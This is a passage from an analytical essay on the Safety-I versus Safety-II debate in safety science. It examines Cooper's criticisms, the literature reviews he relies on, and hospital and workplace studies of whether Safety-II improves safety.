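Cooper adopts Hollnagel's term but defines it more broadly. His "Safety-1" includes safety culture, leadership, teamwork and employee engagement, as well as accident investigation and risk assessment. Almost any practice with a precedent fits a category that broad, so it is not surprising that Cooper finds so little outside it. Hollnagel has an incentive to define Safety-I narrowly, because that makes Safety-II look newer.

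Rae, a sympathetic reader, thought Hollnagel's criticism of existing practice was very clear, but he did not think that dividing the world into Safety-I and Safety-II views produced an equally clear alternative. He was halfway through rereading the book when he recorded the episode of The Safety of Work.

### What would count as new

Safety-II has a weak claim to new ideas, because most of its ideas have precedents in HRO research, Rasmussen's work or the workplace studies. FRAM does qualify as a new method. Safety-II's strongest claim to novelty is that it shifts attention towards ordinary work. If a hospital's safety officer spends all forty hours of her week on incident reports, and her manager moves ten of them to watching ordinary shifts, her job has changed even if she uses only techniques from the 1960s. Whether the change is worth making depends on what she finds in those ten hours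 and what she misses in the incident reports.

This is a modest version of Safety-II, and its supporters do not always keep to it. In The Safety of Work, Rae warns about safety theorists who invite readers to draw a sweeping conclusion, retreat to a modest one when criticized, and later return to the sweeping one. His examples are normal accident theory, which holds that some complex systems will inevitably have accidents, and HRO theory. He leaves Safety-II out for now, but the warning seems to apply to it too. Hollnagel cannot tell critics that he offers only a new perspective and then use that perspective to dismiss cause-and-effect models altogether.

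### Marketing

Cooper thinks promoters sold the New View before anyone had shown that it worked. He reports that regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand had adopted it without peer-reviewed evidence that it reduces injuries. He asks whether safety scientists should have to publish their results before they market related products, or at least attach a caveat to their theories. He gives no figures for sales or fees, but the dates lend his charge some support. By his account, Dekker trademarked "Safety Differently" in 2012, seven years before Provan and colleagues published their description of the new job. The trademark and the talk of anarchy, which Cooper gives as an example of extreme messaging, are evidence about Dekker's approach more than Hollnagel's.

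Carsten Busch, in *Brave New World* (2019), had given a milder warning as someone "all in favour" of the new approaches. He thinks the names contain a judgement, since people tend to hear "new" as better and "II" as an upgrade. He worries about gurus and tribes, and about converts who throw out useful tools. For example, FRAM may give a richer picture of a complicated problem, but asking "why?" a few times is enough to find out why a light isn't working. Busch regards commercialisation as necessary, or at least inevitable, if ideas are to spread, but he expected sellers to water these ones down, imagining work-as-done checklists and "Resilience Black Belts".

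Commercial interests can distort the argument about novelty from either side. Haavik mentions the criticism that science and business are so intertwined in this field that researchers have an extra reason to advertise their differences. A firm with an established programme, such as Cooper's, has a reason to play those differences down. Busch and Cooper read a 2018 article on combining HOP with behaviour-based safety very differently. In a passage about suppliers who relabel old methods to sell them, Busch cites it as an attempt to pass off behavioural safety as the same thing as HOP. Cooper cites it as support for his view that both approaches systematically monitor how workers behave.

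## Evidence about results: does Safety-II make work safer?

Cooper complains that nobody has published peer-reviewed evidence that Safety-II, or the approaches he groups with it, reduces injuries. He seems to have been right about workplace safety in 2020. But he sometimes treats the lack of evidence as a sign that the approach doesn't work. A large trial that found no benefit would suggest that it fails, but Safety-II is largely untested and may still work.

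### The two literature reviews

Cooper relies mainly on two reviews. The larger, *Resilience Engineering: current status of the research and future challenges* by Patriarca, Bergström and colleagues (2018), covers 472 articles, conference papers and book chapters. Cooper points out that they did not report a single one that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. But Patriarca and colleagues were not looking for such effects. They counted how often later authors cited the same works together, took this as a sign that the works covered similar topics, and used factor analysis to sort the field into five themes, one of which was improvisation. The 472 works could have included a study showing that injury rates fell, and the review would have mapped it by topic without reporting that result.

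The other review, by Pillay in 2017, covers 46 works on safety management. Pillay selected papers that defined resilience engineering or set out its measures, dimensions or key concepts, so an injury study would have qualified only if it also did one of these things. But he wrote that quantitative studies of whether resilience engineering is useful as a safety strategy were "entirely missing from the literature". This supports Cooper much better than the larger review does, because Pillay addressed the question directly.

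Cooper rejects the suggestion that more resilience might lead to fewer injuries, saying that Pillay "shows this has not been the case over the past decade". But Pillay found no studies of the question, so the review can't have shown that.

### Cooper's indirect evidence

Without direct tests of Safety-II, Cooper looks for indirect evidence. Australian construction companies have used "positive performance indicators" since 1994. These measure what a company does to manage safety, such as completing inspections, instead of how many people get hurt. Cooper reports that researchers have rarely found a reliable link between the indicators and injuries, and concludes that focusing on what goes right failed to improve safety.

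The indicators are a poor proxy for Safety-II. Companies adopted them about twenty years before Hollnagel's 2014 book, and like the other leading indicators that Cooper credits to Safety-I, they measure safety activity rather than everyday work. If their weak link with injuries is a problem, it is first a problem for conventional safety managers. But Hollnagel's supporters can't assume that a count of successes will track injuries any better.

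Cooper thinks deep-sea fishing gives "the clearest view yet" of the two philosophies in practice. He combines separate studies. In one, skippers kept fishing as conditions worsened, which he calls "pure RE [resilience engineering] philosophy in action". In another, fatal accident rates halved where the industry had formal safety structures.

The skippers were not applying Safety-II. The study of them dates from 2008, several years before Hollnagel proposed Safety-II, and Cooper doesn't mention anyone training them in it or studying their everyday work. A skipper who stays out in a gale for a bigger catch is adapting, but Hollnagel doesn't hold that every adaptation is safe. The halved death rate is good evidence for formal safety structures, which Hollnagel does not ask anyone to abolish in his white paper. To test Safety-II, researchers would have to compare boats that have only those structures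 with boats that have them and also use Safety-II.

Cooper's last piece of indirect evidence is a calculation based on a remark by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who said that a 99.9% success rate would mean two unsafe landings a day at Chicago's O'Hare airport. Cooper applies the same rate to about 125 million American workers. If 99.9% of them had stayed unharmed in 2019, 125,000 could have died, but the actual number was 5,333. He offers the difference, 119,667 deaths, as an illustration of how much a focus on the negative can achieve.

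Cooper's subtraction is right, but his percentages are wrong. The 5,333 deaths among 125 million workers come to about 0.0043%, but he gives 0.000000008%, which would mean one death in the whole American workforce every hundred years. He also gives the remainder after 99.9% as 0.01%, when it is 0.1%. He multiplies 1.7 errors per intensive care patient per day by five million patients a year, which assumes that each patient stays for one day.

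These slips matter less than the choice of 99.9%. Hollnagel doesn't set that target; he wants as many things as possible to go right. About 99.9957% of American workers got through 2019 without a fatal injury, so 99.9% would be a terrible result by his standard too. The 125,000 deaths are also not a forecast of what would happen under Safety-II, so the difference between that number and 5,333 doesn't measure any benefit. The example does show that a success rate can sound excellent and still be unacceptable, which is close to Aven's point about severity.

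### Injuries or everyday work

The two sides also disagree about what a fair test would measure. Cooper insists on counting injuries. He likes some other measures, including the percent-safe score from behavioural safety, but says that none can replace injury counts, because people can still get hurt when the score is high.

Verhagen, De Vos and colleagues (2022) reply in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* that judging Safety-II by Safety-I measures, such as adverse event rates or adherence to protocols, "appears paradoxical". They suggest assessing an organisation's ability to learn or respond in a similar way to how teachers often assess competence, through portfolios and reflection.

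They are right about protocols, since a nurse who sensibly departs from a bad rule would count as a failure if compliance were the measure. Their argument is weaker for adverse events. Hollnagel and his co-authors recommended Safety-II to health care as a way to harm fewer patients, and a hospital could compile an excellent portfolio of reflections without achieving that.

Injury counts do have a serious weakness, because most workplaces have too few injuries to learn much from. Suppose a factory averages four injuries a year, and they occur independently, so that the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. Even if nothing changes, the factory will record two or fewer injuries in about 24% of years, and six or more in about 21%. A manager who introduced Safety-II in January could easily see injuries halve by December through luck. But if the programme really halved the rate, to two a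 year, the factory would still record four or more injuries in about 14% of years, and the manager might abandon something that worked.

Studying more sites solves much of this problem. Thirty such factories would together average 120 injuries a year, and the chance of that total falling to 60 by luck alone is less than one in a million. With records for the three years before the change and the three years after, researchers would have a good chance of detecting even a 20% reduction, from 360 injuries to 288.

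Cooper would prefer experiments, but failing those he proposes a desk study of the corporate responsibility reports of companies that have adopted New View approaches. It would need a sample of more than 30, several years of data before and after the change, and matched companies that had not adopted these approaches. The matching is important because firms often try something new after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. Cooper also points out that New View companies keep using older methods, so nobody can tell which of the two reduced injuries. Matching helps with this too, because if both groups of companies keep the older methods, researchers can attribute more of any difference to the new ones.

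The design's weak point is that it relies on companies' reports about themselves. Cooper complains elsewhere that some employers suppress injury reports. A programme that made workers more willing to speak up could also raise the number of recorded injuries even if fewer people got hurt. Deaths and hospital admissions are harder to hide but rarer, so a study using them would need many more sites.

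### Studies in hospitals

There has been little testing so far, most of it in hospitals. Verhagen and colleagues, including Mark Sujan, who also writes on resilience engineering, found in 2022 that studies which developed and evaluated a Safety-II intervention "seem scarce". Many researchers had used FRAM to describe work in detail but struggled to show that the work had then improved.

Verhagen and colleagues suggest that some evidence might come from re-examining older successes. Hospitals in the Michigan Keystone project reduced catheter-related bloodstream infections by introducing a package of measures that included a checklist, a supply cart and more authority for nurses. Teams had to adapt the checklist to their own wards, which Verhagen and colleagues see as bringing work-as-imagined closer to work-as-done. This adaptation may well be part of the reason the project succeeded. But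 a supporter of Safety-I can credit the checklist itself, and researchers would need to compare adapted and unadapted checklists to settle the question.

*Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of 22 articles describing 16 tools. The reviewers searched eight databases in February 2023 and screened 5,298 records, leaving out FRAM because others had already reviewed it. Seventeen of the articles were empirical. Most of these tested whether a tool gave insight into everyday work or improved staff morale, and few measured what happened to patients.

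Two studies that measured clinical results appeared before Cooper's article, so his claim that no peer-reviewed evidence existed was a little too strong, at least outside workplace safety. In a British acute medical unit, staff picked a "save of the month", worked out why care had gone well, and tried to make those conditions more common. Cardiac arrests fell by more than half. In a British children's intensive care unit, staff received praise for prescribing antibiotics to a gold standard, and antibiotic use fell by 6.5%.

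Birkeli and colleagues rate both studies as high quality, but each covers a single unit, so other changes there could explain some of the improvement. The antibiotic study is also an odd example of Safety-II, because staff earned praise for meeting a standard set in advance.

Hollnagel was more directly involved in a Swedish project. *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* (Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros, 2022) examines short staff meetings at a neonatal intensive care unit in Jönköping. The unit developed the meetings in close cooperation with Hollnagel, who attended one of the early ones. Staff spent five to ten minutes on questions such as "How have we succeeded today?" Wahl and colleagues surveyed them four times between October 2018 and December 2020 and received 151 responses in total. Most measures of safety culture did not change. The only significant change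 over time was a worsening in answers to a question about whether people pointed out that something was about to go wrong.

This was a weak test. There was no comparison unit, the pandemic began before the last survey, and the unit cut the meetings from daily to twice a week and did not always hold those. Scores were also high from the start, which left little room for improvement. The median for the statement "In my workplace, we learn from what works well" was 4 out of 5 in all four surveys. The interviews may be more informative. Most staff liked the meetings but found it hard to understand and describe things that had gone well, which people need to do to learn from success.

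Roos, Zwaan and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process*, avoided this problem by watching the work themselves. They followed 40 patients through a Dutch emergency department and looked for differences in how doctors and nurses worked. For example, staff took blood at triage from two of seven patients, while others waited for hours. The department agreed to make this routine, and in the next round of observations staff took blood at triage from six of nine patients. The department made five such changes, and staff followed each one in 67% to 100% of the cases the researchers observed afterwards.

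Roos and colleagues did not design their study to test whether diagnosis improved. They also acknowledge that their changes reduced variation, which is closer to Safety-I thinking. That isn't necessarily a failure, since they left other variations alone when these seemed to suit the circumstances. But reducing variation makes their study better evidence for observing everyday work than for leaving it flexible.

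The best-controlled of these studies is also the most disappointing for supporters. *No effect of learning from excellence on patient safety culture* (Birkeli, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Learning from Excellence, a scheme in which staff report a colleague's good work and sometimes discuss how to repeat it. A recovery unit for surgical patients at a Norwegian university hospital introduced the scheme in November 2022, while an intensive care unit at the same hospital did not. The researchers compared nurses' answers to the annual staff survey in 2021–2022 with those in 2023–2024. Relative to the intensive care unit, the recovery unit improved slightly on work engagement, teamwork and working conditions and got slightly worse on safety climate, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

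The results don't justify the words "no effect" in the title. The recovery unit had about 80 staff and the intensive care unit about 130. If 70% of them give positive answers, the 95% margin of error on the comparison is about 13 percentage points in either direction, even if everyone replies every year and all the answers are independent. The study could therefore easily miss a real improvement of eight points. It gives some reason to doubt that the scheme had a large effect on nurses' opinions in that unit, but almost no evidence about whether it affected harm to patients, which the researchers did not measure.

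Researchers within resilience engineering admit that the evidence is thin. Herrera and colleagues ask for "more solid empirical evidence" that the measures the field recommends to managers improve everyday work. Their review covers several industries but is not systematic. In shipping, they found that authors argue for the potential of resilience engineering but seldom provide data. They also describe an American Airlines programme that applies Safety-II through observations and teams devoted to learning, but they give no accident results for it.

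### Are the older methods proven?

Supporters of Safety-II can reply that the evidence for other approaches to safety is not much better. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argue that every safety theory has produced many publications but very few evaluations of interventions, and that most of those evaluations are poor. They include behavioural safety, risk assessment, resilience engineering and Safety-II in this criticism, and conclude that safety scientists have no empirical basis for preferring one way of managing safety to another. Provan was also criticising his own side, since he co-wrote the description of the Safety-II professional's job.

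Rae and colleagues want theorists to make and test predictions that their rivals would not make. A supporter of Safety-II might predict, for instance, that a hospital will prevent more harm by observing ordinary shifts than by spending the same hours on incident reports. Like Hollnagel, Rae and colleagues would also rather researchers study work than accidents.

Cooper, by contrast, calls Safety-I methods "proven". He cites ten areas of research in their support, from safety culture to safety leadership, though he admits that some of this research "leaves much to be desired". But a safety climate survey measures opinions and a root cause analysis explains an accident, so people can study both for decades without showing that either prevents injuries. Some of Cooper's own remarks also count against "proven". He writes that the many new safety regulations in Britain have not affected death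 rates as intended. He also cites a comparison of British construction companies in which those with a "zero accidents" policy and those without one differed by a single serious case over four years.

Controlled studies in hospitals have also found mixed results for conventional methods. *Defining and Measuring Organizational Transformation in Health Care*, a systematic review, includes an evaluation of the Safer Patients Initiative, a British programme to reduce harm from medical errors. The evaluators compared four hospitals in the programme with 18 others, and only one of 11 changes in survey measures favoured the programme.

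*Improving Patient Safety Culture Perceptions in Resource‐Limited Operating Rooms* (2026) reports on a surgical checklist at Sahloul University Hospital in Tunisia. The share of staff who rated patient safety as acceptable or better rose from 70.7% to 82.4%, with no significant change in the comparison group. This is a clearer success than in the Norwegian study of Learning from Excellence, but both studies measured opinions. In *Implementation of safety management systems (SMS) in healthcare*, de Bell, Zhelev and colleagues (2026) said they were reviewing these systems, which are on Cooper's list, because health care still needed evidence on whether they could support patient safety.

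So "proven" is too strong for much of Safety-I, at least by the standard that Cooper applies to Safety-II. But the older methods still have better evidence than Safety-II. Cooper can point to halved death rates in fishing, and supporters of Safety-II have no comparable result for deaths at work.

Some of them make Cooper's mistake in reverse. *Learning does not just happen* (2023), a study of learning tools from the resilience side, cites figures showing that hospitals still harm between 5% and 10% of their patients after two decades of effort, and suggests that this could mean Safety-I methods are inadequate. That is possible, but the rate might have risen without those methods, for example because hospitals were treating older and sicker patients. A flat rate is also no evidence that Safety-II would lower it.

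A proper trial of Safety-II looks feasible. *Effectiveness- and cost effectiveness of a structured method* (Lohela-Karlsson, Ersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to test a Swedish method for managing staff and patient safety together. It uses a stepped-wedge design, in which every group of workplaces eventually gets the method, but the groups start at different times, in random order, so those still waiting serve as a comparison. A health service could introduce Safety-II the same way and record both the harm to patients and how well everyday work goes.
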